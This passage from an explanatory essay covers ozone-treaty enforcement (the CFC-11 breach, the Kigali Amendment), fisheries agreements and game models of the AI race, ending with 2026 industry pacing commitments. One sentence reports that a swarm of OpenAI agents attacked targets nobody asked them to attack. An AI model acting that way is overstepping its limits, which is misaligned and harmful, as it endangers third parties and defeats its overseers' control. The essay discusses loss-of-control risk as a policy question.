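Sunstein's explanation therefore fits the United States best, and Barrett's fits the countries that gained less. Because the largest economy wanted to act anyway, the ozone treaty had to change the incentives of far fewer countries than a climate treaty does. The trade ban was also easier to design than a climate penalty because it covered a short list of chemicals and the products containing them. Almost everything countries trade causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so a similar ban for the climate would have to be far broader.

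### The return of CFC-11

The treaty's worst known breach involved CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. Members had to stop producing it by 2010 and reported that they had. The gas still leaks from old foam and cooling equipment, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. From 2013 it fell more slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that somebody was probably making it again.

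Scientists could tell this from air measurements alone. Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists know roughly how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, so they can calculate new emissions from the measured concentrations. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown.

To find the source, a second team used two measuring stations in eastern Asia. When polluted air arrived with extra CFC-11, the researchers used wind records to trace it, mainly to Shandong and Hebei, two provinces in eastern China. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, rose and fell in a similar pattern in the same region. This suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from new production rather than leaks from old foam.

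NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) gives the estimated emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise (2008–2012) | 56 | 7 |
| During the rise (from 2014) | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

World emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 17,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000. The totals are less certain, with a margin of about 10,000 tonnes. The fall began before the pandemic, so lockdowns did not cause it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher checks. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, also credit timely reporting and action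 by Chinese industry and government.

The breach lasted about five years before anyone announced it. Montzka and colleagues estimate that factories made between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2013 to 2018, much of which is still inside foam and will leak out for years. If the fall in emissions lasts, the harm to the ozone layer should be small.

Emissions fell without any formal trade penalty, which partly supports Chayes and Chayes's view that exposure would often be enough. But the cheats were apparently factories breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain by protecting them. If the government itself had wanted the CFC-11, publicity might have achieved much less. The measurements were valuable because they did not depend on what members reported. However, they could identify a province but not a factory, and Chinese inspectors found only a small part of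 the production that the measurements implied.

Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall in world emissions, plus or minus 30 percentage points. As of 2021, researchers had not determined where the rest of the fall occurred, because monitoring networks do not cover enough of the world. Emissions in 2019 were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above the level scientists would have expected without illegal production.

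### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut HFCs as well and added an article on them to the *Montreal Protocol* (1987). The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 parties had ratified it by 2025. Rich countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80%, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut by 85%.

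The amendment uses the same tools as the original treaty. The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for the change, and from 2033 members must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not joined. In 2022 the US Senate, which had unanimously opposed Kyoto's approach, approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers had already developed replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the amendment, much as DuPont had supported controls on CFCs.

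HFC-23, the gas that earned many credits under Kyoto, is harder to control because factories produce it as an unwanted by-product and can release it into the air. The Kigali Amendment requires members to destroy it as far as practicable. Researchers found that global emissions reached a record high in 2018, although China and India, the main producers, had announced measures that should have cut them sharply. As with CFC-11, the atmospheric measurements did not match what governments had reported.

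## Fisheries agreements: disputed shares, newcomers and cheating

Governments also misreport or dispute how many fish their boats catch. But far fewer countries share a fish stock than share the ozone layer. They often number fewer than ten, meet every year and take advice from the same scientists. Many of their agreements fail even though these conditions should make negotiating fairly easy.

### Why more fleets earn less

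In the standard economic model of a fishery, a stock of X fish grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year, where r is the rate at which fish multiply when they have plenty of room and K is the largest stock the sea can feed. If E boats each catch a share q of the fish, growth and catch balance when

X = K(1 − qE/r).

Each extra boat therefore lowers the long-run stock, and with it the earnings of every boat, by the same amount.

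Suppose that each boat earns $12,000 a week, minus $1,000 for every boat fishing the stock, including itself. A single owner would send six boats and earn $36,000. Two owners who did not coordinate would send four each. If one sends four, the other earns $16,000 by sending four as well, but only $15,000 by sending three or five. Each owner considers how much an extra boat reduces his own fleet's earnings, but not how much it reduces the other's.

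| Fleets | Boats per fleet | All boats | Total profit | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | $36,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | $32,000 | 89% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | $20,000 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10.9 | $11,900 | 33% |

In general, n fleets that do not coordinate keep 4n/(n + 1)² of the highest possible profit.

Two fleets can fix this with a pact to send three boats each, since both then earn $18,000 instead of $16,000. Three fleets could send two each and earn $12,000 apiece. But if one leaves and the other two keep cooperating, the pair sends four boats in total, the leaver sends four of its own, and the leaver earns $16,000. A member that secretly sends four boats also earns $16,000. To keep all three from leaving or cheating, the pact would have to give each of them $16,000, or $48,000 in total, but the fishery yields only $36,000, so no division of shares would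 work. The pact could still hold if everybody knew that one departure would end it, because each fleet would then earn only $9,000.

Cooperation is harder in this model than in the climate example, where it was possible among three countries. Fleets that hold back leave fish that make it worthwhile for others to send more boats, whereas emissions cuts by some countries give the others no reason to emit more.

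Pintassilgo, Kronbak and Lindroos (2014), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, reviewed studies that applied such models to real stocks, including herring, mackerel and bluefin tuna. The usual formulas for dividing the gains rarely kept every country in the agreement, even when countries could pay one another. For cod in the Baltic Sea, a formula that started from what each country could get by free riding did better.

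### Newcomers on the high seas

Any state may let its ships fish on the high seas, the waters beyond national control. Suppose two fleets have kept to their pact, the stock has recovered, and a third fleet arrives. If the first two keep to six boats between them, the newcomer sends three, and each fleet earns $9,000. The founders' earnings fall by half, and the newcomer gave up no catch to help the stock recover. The founders have less reason to rebuild the stock if they expect this.

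The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers stocks that move between national waters and the high seas. Under the agreement, states are to manage these stocks through regional organisations, and only states that join an organisation or follow its rules may fish. But any state with "a real interest" in the fishery can join. The economist Gordon Munro considers this close to open membership, a criticism that Pintassilgo and colleagues repeat.

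The agreement lists what an organisation should consider in setting a newcomer's share, such as the state of the stock, the newcomer's past fishing and the needs of coastal communities. It gives no formula, so everybody's share has to be reconsidered with each newcomer. A state that refuses to join can also keep fishing, because the agreement binds only states that have ratified it. Members may board and inspect one another's ships on the high seas, but need the flag state's consent to board a non-member's ship.

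### Two-hundred-mile zones

One way to deal with too many fleets is to exclude most of them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gave coastal states control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores. About nine-tenths of the world's marine catch comes from these waters. In the model, replacing ten competing fleets with one owner raises the profit from a stock from a third of what is possible to all of it. The owner no longer needs a treaty, and its courts can fine boats that break the rules.

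The gain from national fishing zones depends on each country controlling its own boats. Canada took over most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland in 1977 and expanded its fleet, then closed the fishery in 1992 because the cod had collapsed. Fish also cross zone boundaries. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler that was fishing just outside the Canadian zone. Stocks shared between countries still supply about a third of the marine catch, according to Pintassilgo and colleagues. For these stocks, the zones cut the number of parties to a few, as with north-east Atlantic mackerel.

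### How countries claim mackerel

Mackerel spawn off western Europe and swim north in summer to feed. From 1999 the European Union (EU), Norway and the Faroe Islands divided most of the catch. Around 2006 the fish began to spread north-west into Icelandic waters. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,000 tonnes in 2008.

Countries can claim a share based on their past catches or on "zonal attachment", the part of the stock that lives in their waters. Iceland had caught almost no mackerel in the past, so it stressed the mackerel now in its zone, where it said they gained about half their body weight. Østhagen, Spijkers and Totland (2020), in *Collapse of cooperation?*, report that Norway put Iceland's zonal attachment at about 5%, while Iceland asked for 16%. The other states had refused to admit Iceland to the talks until 2010 and then offered it 0.31% of the catch. The states disagreed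 partly about facts, because scientists could not say exactly where the fish were or whether they would stay.

The three-party agreement collapsed in 2010. The Faroe Islands also wanted more, and raised their catch from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. In 2013 the EU banned imports of Faroese mackerel and herring, and the Faroes complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The following year the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed on a new division, without Iceland, and the EU lifted the ban. The ban did not make the Faroes back down, since they ended up with a far larger share than before the dispute, but it may have sped up a deal. That deal expired at the end of 2020, as the United Kingdom left the EU's fisheries policy and became a separate party.

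Østhagen and two co-authors argue that each state held out because it expected to win eventually, and that the fishing industry strongly influenced governments, especially in Iceland and the Faroes. Ellefsen (2013), in *The Stability of Fishing Agreements with Entry*, modelled Iceland's arrival and found that it made agreement less stable and that the larger players would have to give up the most to bring Iceland in.

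### Too many quotas for one stock

Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends a maximum catch to all the parties. Without a deal, each country set its own quota as its preferred share of roughly that amount, and the shares added up to more than 100%. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) reports that catches since 2010 have exceeded the advice by 39% on average. The table shows some of the years.

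| | Advised maximum (thousand tonnes) | Sum of quotas (thousand tonnes) | Excess | Spawning stock (million tonnes) | Fishing pressure (100% = highest sustainable rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 38% | 12.9 | 72% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 81% | 8.7 | 59% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% | 6.0 | 94% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% | 4.2 | 131% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% | 2.7 | 152% |

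The stock fell by almost four-fifths in eleven years, and by 2025 it was below 3.1 million tonnes, the level under which it may fail to replenish itself. The last column suggests that the quotas were not the only cause. Scientists reassessed the stock in 2025 and concluded that it had been larger than they had thought, so countries had been fishing at a sustainable rate until 2021. The number of young fish joining the stock had dropped from about 26 billion a year in 2012 and 2013 to about 3 billion in 2023 and 2024. Catches from 2016 to 2024 exceeded the advice by about 2.2 million tonnes in total, while the spawning stock shrank by 8.6 million, although the extra fish caught would also have bred.

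FiskerForum, a fishing news site, reported that the reassessment cast doubt on claims of overfishing. That doubt is reasonable for the years before 2022, but countries have since kept their quotas high even as the stock shrank and restraint mattered most.

### The mackerel deal for 2026

For 2026 the scientists advised a cut of 70%, to 174,357 tonnes. In November 2025 the EU proposed this limit at the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages the waters beyond the national zones, but most members opposed it. They also declined to ban the transfer of fish between ships at sea (transhipment), which makes catches harder to trace, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025).

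In December, Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made their own deal. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gives the four a combined 79.45% of it. The shares apply through 2028 and continue after that unless a party gives a year's notice. In 2024 the four took 71% of the catch, and the EU, Greenland and Russia took the other 29%. The deal left those three about a fifth. Europêche, the EU fishing industry's lobby, complained that the deal rewarded countries for years of inflated quotas. Such rewards create a perverse incentive to catch more now and so claim a larger share later.

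The EU followed the advice at the start of the year, but in March it too based its quota on 299,010 tonnes. FiskerForum's *No let-up in mackerel management logjam* (2026) quotes a Commission official saying this would ensure "a level playing field" for EU fishers. By then the coastal states' quotas added up to about 108% of the limit, and Russia had set itself another 67,548 tonnes. The total of roughly 390,000 tonnes is more than twice the advice, and NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) puts the expected catch at about 400,000 tonnes.

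About 91,000 of the roughly 216,000 tonnes above the advice came from the dispute over shares, because a settled division of the limit would have kept the total at 299,010. The other 125,000 arose because the four set the limit above the advice, even though they had settled their own shares. This second part shows the incentive to overfish most clearly. A country with a tenth of the fishery keeps all of an extra tonne it catches today but bears only about a tenth of the resulting loss in later years.

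The split is rough, since the dispute over shares adds to the catch only because a country without a deal can keep fishing, which is also free riding. If countries had to stop fishing until they agreed, they would probably settle sooner. The higher limit also had some scientific support. PelAC (2026), an advisory council to the EU, objected that a late change in the assumed number of young fish had cut the advised catch from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357. ICES put the chance that the stock would still be below the danger level in 2027 at 50% with the lower catch and 57% with the higher one. At 435,000 tonnes, somewhat more than the expected catch, it was 65%.

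Negotiation costs explain little of this. Delegations met in London in October and November 2025, the EU convened several more rounds in early 2026, and everybody knew who the parties were and what they wanted.

### Measures against Russia

In June 2026 the other NEAFC members limited Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. Since 28 August, ships from member countries may not refuel Russian vessels carrying more than that or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland apply the same restrictions in their own waters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Norway and the Faroe Islands are not on that list, which leaves a gap in the restrictions.

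This could be seen as enforcement or as another form of bargaining. In Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars*, Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, said Russia had historically caught 20 to 22% of the stock and called the limit "a pretty obvious quota grab". The Commission denied this and said Russia had raised its claimed share fivefold. On ICES's figures, Russia has taken between 8% and 15% of the total catch since 2012. Hughes's figure may be higher because it measures Russia's catch against the scientific advice. In 2018, for example, Russia caught 118,000 tonnes, which was 21% of the advised maximum but only 12% of the total catch.

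The stock has since improved. For 2027 the scientists advise a catch of up to 352,938 tonnes, double what they advised for 2026 but less than the expected 2026 catch. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, told Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, that the recovery vindicated the states that had set the 2026 limit. But the timing doesn't support this, because the *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), based on a summer trawl survey, found an above-average number of two-year-old mackerel, which hatched in 2024, before anyone had set a quota for 2026. A growing stock may make it easier to divide the catch, since a country can accept a smaller share without landing fewer fish.

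Bjørndal, Arnason and colleagues (2026) found in *Instability in international fisheries cooperation* that agreements on the region's herring and blue whiting, like those on mackerel, keep breaking down, and that none of the three stocks is under cooperative management.

### How bluefin tuna recovered

In the 2000s, Atlantic bluefin tuna, which is prized for sushi, was a worse case than mackerel. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which has about fifty members, set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean in 2007. Its scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000. A review that ICCAT commissioned called its management of the fish "an international disgrace".

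Several things changed around 2010:

- **Quotas.** ICCAT cut the limit to 13,500 tonnes in 2010 and 12,900 in 2011, close to what its scientists advised. Each country had a fixed share, and those that had overfished had to pay the fish back from later quotas.
- **Catch documents.** From 2008 every consignment needed a certificate, validated by a government, that followed the fish from the boat or fattening farm to the buyer. Japan, which bought most of the catch, could refuse fish without one.
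- **Port and sea checks.** Boats could land or transfer bluefin only in designated ports. Observers sailed on the large net boats, whose season shrank to about a month.
- **Trade restrictions.** In the 1990s ICCAT had already told members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose flags foreign owners used to escape the limits. Panama tightened control of its ships, and ICCAT lifted its ban.

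Members also faced the bigger threat of a worldwide ban on trade in the fish, which Monaco proposed in late 2009 under the convention on endangered species. The proposal failed in March 2010, but it was pending when ICCAT made its deepest cut.

In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern", and by 2023 the catch limit had risen to more than 40,000 tonnes. The recovery was due partly to some good breeding years in the 2000s, not only to the rules. Cheating also continued. In 2018 Europol announced 79 arrests over a ring that smuggled Mediterranean bluefin through Spain.

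Still, the recovery fits the enforcement view better than the bargaining-cost view, since ICCAT had met every year throughout the decline. ICCAT also manages yellowfin tuna, and Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that in November 2026 members again failed to divide the yellowfin catch, which has exceeded the limit for twelve years. Without national shares, an inspector cannot tell which country has caught too much, so members have to agree on shares before enforcement can start. Bluefin also had an advantage over mackerel, because a few wealthy markets buy nearly all of it and each fish is valuable enough to justify the paperwork.

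### Fishers who make their own rules

Fishers have also limited their own catches without a treaty or much help from a government. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a case from Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places for their nets. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of named sites, spaced so that no net blocked the fish from reaching the next. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for the sites. They then each move one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, which gives everyone an equal chance at the good places.

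Monitoring the rotation takes almost no effort, because whoever is due at a good site will be there that morning and will notice anyone who has taken it. The fishers settle the few disputes in the local coffeehouse. The system does more to limit conflict over sites than to limit the total catch, so it solves an easier problem than the one the mackerel states face.

Penalties among lobster fishers in Maine start small, as Ostrom recommended. The anthropologist James Acheson found that the fishers of each harbour defend their own waters, although any licensed fisher may legally work there. They may first warn an intruder by tying a knot around his buoy. If he stays, someone cuts his traps loose.

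Local agreements, like the treaties, are vulnerable to newcomers. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, large trawlers, charter boats and amateurs moved in after the fishery began to do well, and the fishers never agreed on rules. The lasting arrangements that Ostrom studied had monitoring and graduated penalties, as well as clear limits on who could take part and a government that let participants organise. States can copy the penalties more easily than the limits on who may fish, because the high seas remain open to newcomers.

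### The agreement on fishing subsidies

Governments also pay their fleets to fish, for example by subsidising fuel or new boats. The fishing model shows why they find it hard to stop. Suppose one of the two uncoordinated fleets gets a subsidy of $3,000 per boat. It sends six boats instead of four, and the other fleet cuts from four to three. The table shows each country's profit after deducting the subsidy, with country A's first.

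| | B pays no subsidy | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays no subsidy** | $16,000, $16,000 | $9,000, $18,000 |
| **A subsidises** | $18,000, $9,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with $10,000 instead of $16,000.

In June 2022 WTO members adopted an Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025 after two-thirds of them had accepted it. It bans subsidies for illegal and unreported fishing, for fishing on overfished stocks unless the government is rebuilding them, and for fishing on the high seas where no organisation sets rules. A member can challenge another's subsidies through the WTO's dispute procedure, which can end in trade penalties.

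The negotiators postponed the harder question of subsidies that make fleets too large for stocks that are still healthy. The main draft would let a big subsidiser continue if it showed that it kept its stocks at a sustainable level. India objects that this suits rich countries, which can afford the monitoring needed to show this, and has asked that developing countries be allowed to keep subsidising fishing within their own zones for 25 years. Other members fear that long exemptions would let new fleets grow as large as the old ones. WTO members decide by consensus, so any of them can block the text, and ministers failed to agree on it in Abu Dhabi in 2024.

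The whole 2022 agreement will end if members have not adopted the wider rules within four years of its taking effect, by September 2029, unless they decide to keep it. This deadline gives members that value the present bans a reason to agree on the wider rules. But it also strengthens the bargaining position of a government that would be happy to see the bans disappear, because that government only has to wait.

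## Do bargaining costs explain the AI race?

Two governments that subsidise their fishing fleets both end up poorer, yet neither gains by stopping alone. Many people describe the competition to build the most capable AI this way. The race is a good test of the three views because so few parties are in front. Four American developers lead the field: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and the AI arm of SpaceX (formerly xAI). Chinese developers are some months behind.

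If bargaining costs are the main obstacle, a deal should follow quickly and hold once the heads of the AI companies agree that they should slow down. If the problem is free riding, each company would praise a slowdown, take the steps that require little sacrifice, and wait for rules that bind its rivals before doing more. If the problem is holdouts, a party whose consent the others need, perhaps the Chinese government or the leading company, would refuse or demand special terms, and the others would be unable to tell how much it would really lose by agreeing.

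The free-riding prediction holds only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, companies that trusted each other to slow down would do so without anyone forcing them.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus s is highest wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

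Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time with n teams. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

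| | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 50% | 0% |
| 5 teams | 80% | 60% |

Two hostile teams that cut precautions each win half the time, as they would if both took full precautions, so the extra danger gains them nothing. Their race works like a prisoner's dilemma, but this depends on their enmity, e. If e is 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad for a team as losing, and even ten teams take full precautions.

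If each team in the race learns its own skill, the risk for two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%, because weaker teams take bigger risks. It stays at 67% if they also learn each other's skill. Companies that share information with one another might therefore race harder, unless they also agree on how to use it.

### When a pause becomes a stag hunt

People who want their country to race often assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view, disputing its assumptions that the winner can dominate the loser and that racing adds little danger.

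A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how the danger changes the game. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) first has a probability q of losing control of it, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Otherwise the winner gains W. If D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, a side that races while its rival pauses can expect (1 − q)W − qD, and a side that pauses alongside its rival gets 0. Pausing is the better reply to a pause if

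q > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, have both put the risk at 10% or more.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, q is 10%, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. The table shows one side's expected payoff for two values of the catastrophe.

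| | Catastrophe costs 40: rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 40: rival races | Catastrophe costs 200: rival pauses | Catastrophe costs 200: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −13 | 0 | −29 |
| **Race** | 5 | −4 | −11 | −20 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 40, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the loss is 200, each side does better by doing the same as its rival.

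The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses when both pause. But the worse losing is, the surer each side must be that the other will pause. In the stag hunt above, a side should pause if it is at least 45% sure that the other will. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, it would have to be 71% sure. Each additional rival makes it harder to be sure enough. If three rivals are each 90% likely to pause, independently of one another, all three pause only 73% of the time.

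A leader's personal stakes can also differ from the country's. A reader of the post pointed out that superintelligence might let an ageing leader live far longer, which would make winning more valuable to them.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to two states. Each chooses to race or to pause until its AI is safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state can still win, but is less likely to if the other state races.

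C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, is how much worse losing is than winning. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds.

| | Pausing can be stable if C is above | Pausing is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage 1, small leads matter a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 1, technology more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
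| Winner's advantage 0.7, small leads matter a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds they are in a stag hunt, and above the second each does best to pause even if the other races. So a state moves towards pausing if it comes to believe that losing control would be worse, that the winner would gain less of an advantage over the loser, or that a small lead would not decide the race.

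An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose that C is 2, the winner's advantage is 1, small leads matter a lot, and one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader then does best to pause, whatever the laggard does. The laggard does best to race, because its only realistic chance of winning is to cut corners while the leader pauses.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reached a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. They argue that if superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control of the AI. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as a stag hunt.

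The mathematics is sound, but it does not show what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues infer from open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes that concern is rising, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But voters' concern is a poor guide to a president's beliefs. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to a winner's advantage close to 1. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause.

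### Firms that would over-automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case that lower bargaining costs would not stop one kind of AI race, which concerns jobs rather than safety. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps all the savings, but the workers then spend less, and that loss is spread across every firm that sells to them.

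Suppose seven firms each have 1,000 jobs paying $100,000. AI can do each job for $30,000, which saves $70,000, but the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily with each additional job, from nothing for the first to $100,000 for the last. Each laid-off worker spends $35,000 less on the seven firms' products, a loss of $5,000 per firm.

Each firm counts only its own $5,000, so it automates 65% of its jobs, the point at which the next job costs $65,000 to fit in. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 and stop at 35%.

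| | Jobs automated | Each firm's gain compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven cooperate | 35% | $6.1 million |
| Each decides alone | 65% | $1.6 million |
| One firm leaves and the other six cooperate | 65% and 40% | $9.1 million for the firm that leaves |

All seven firms would do better with an agreement, but each would do better still by leaving it. Restraint has the same pattern of costs and benefits as pollution cuts in the ten-country example, so at most three of the seven would stay.

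Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider workers whose AI agents bargain for them, much as Krier proposes. These agents could win severance pay, which would reduce the problem because the workers would keep spending. But most of the damage falls on rival firms, which take no part in the negotiation between a worker's agent and her employer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that "the fundamental obstacle is incentive compatibility, not transaction costs". They propose a tax, which in this example would be $30,000 per automated job.

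The conclusion holds for transaction costs in the narrow sense, but one of the paper's reasons for expecting a pact to fail is that firms cannot observe how much their rivals have automated, which is a monitoring cost. The size of the problem also depends on what happens to the workers. If they quickly found better-paid jobs, spending would rise, and firms would automate too little. In the model, laid-off workers cut their spending at the few firms that dismissed them, whereas in a large economy that spending is spread over thousands of businesses.

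The same reasoning applies to safety if a company keeps the profit from a faster release and shares the danger with everyone else. But a catastrophe would also harm the company, and if it is bad enough, the company's own share of the harm can be reason enough to hold back.

### Agreement in nine hours

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories. According to The AI Daily Brief, the statement said competitive pressure kept any single company or country from slowing down alone.

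At 10 a.m. on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records how quickly the others agreed. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each company host outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also proposed that governments seek an understanding with China.

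The leaders of four rival companies publicly endorsed the same plan within a working day, without lawyers or a conference. It would be hard to design a negotiation that took less time or effort. But they had agreed on a direction, not on terms, and Berkowitz wondered whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

### What the companies did next

Anthropic brought in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do so. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its IPO, citing safety work.

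On 29 September the leading companies joined President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can find problems, but hiring them does not by itself slow the companies down.

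In late November Amodei announced steps that directly affect how fast Anthropic develops models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

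Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much difference each wait would make, using medians from an uncertain model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
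| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland calculated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

Meanwhile, AI development continued. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

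This pattern fits the free-riding view best. Anthropic will wait 14 days alone and would accept four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too, much as a country sets a low carbon price by itself and a higher one under a treaty. If the companies were in a stag hunt and believed one another, the September endorsements should have led to larger steps. But they may not have believed one another, since even a company that planned to race would gain by persuading the others to slow down.

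Two facts complicate this reading. Eleven weeks passed between the September endorsements and Amodei's November announcement, which is little time to negotiate a hard agreement. In June, Anthropic had already said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A player in a stag hunt would make the same offer, though it requires no sacrifice until somebody accepts it.

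Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also relies on a "Race to the Top" that needs no agreement, in which good practices help a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a safety-minded company must stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes the others to build faster too.

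### Did the companies mean it?

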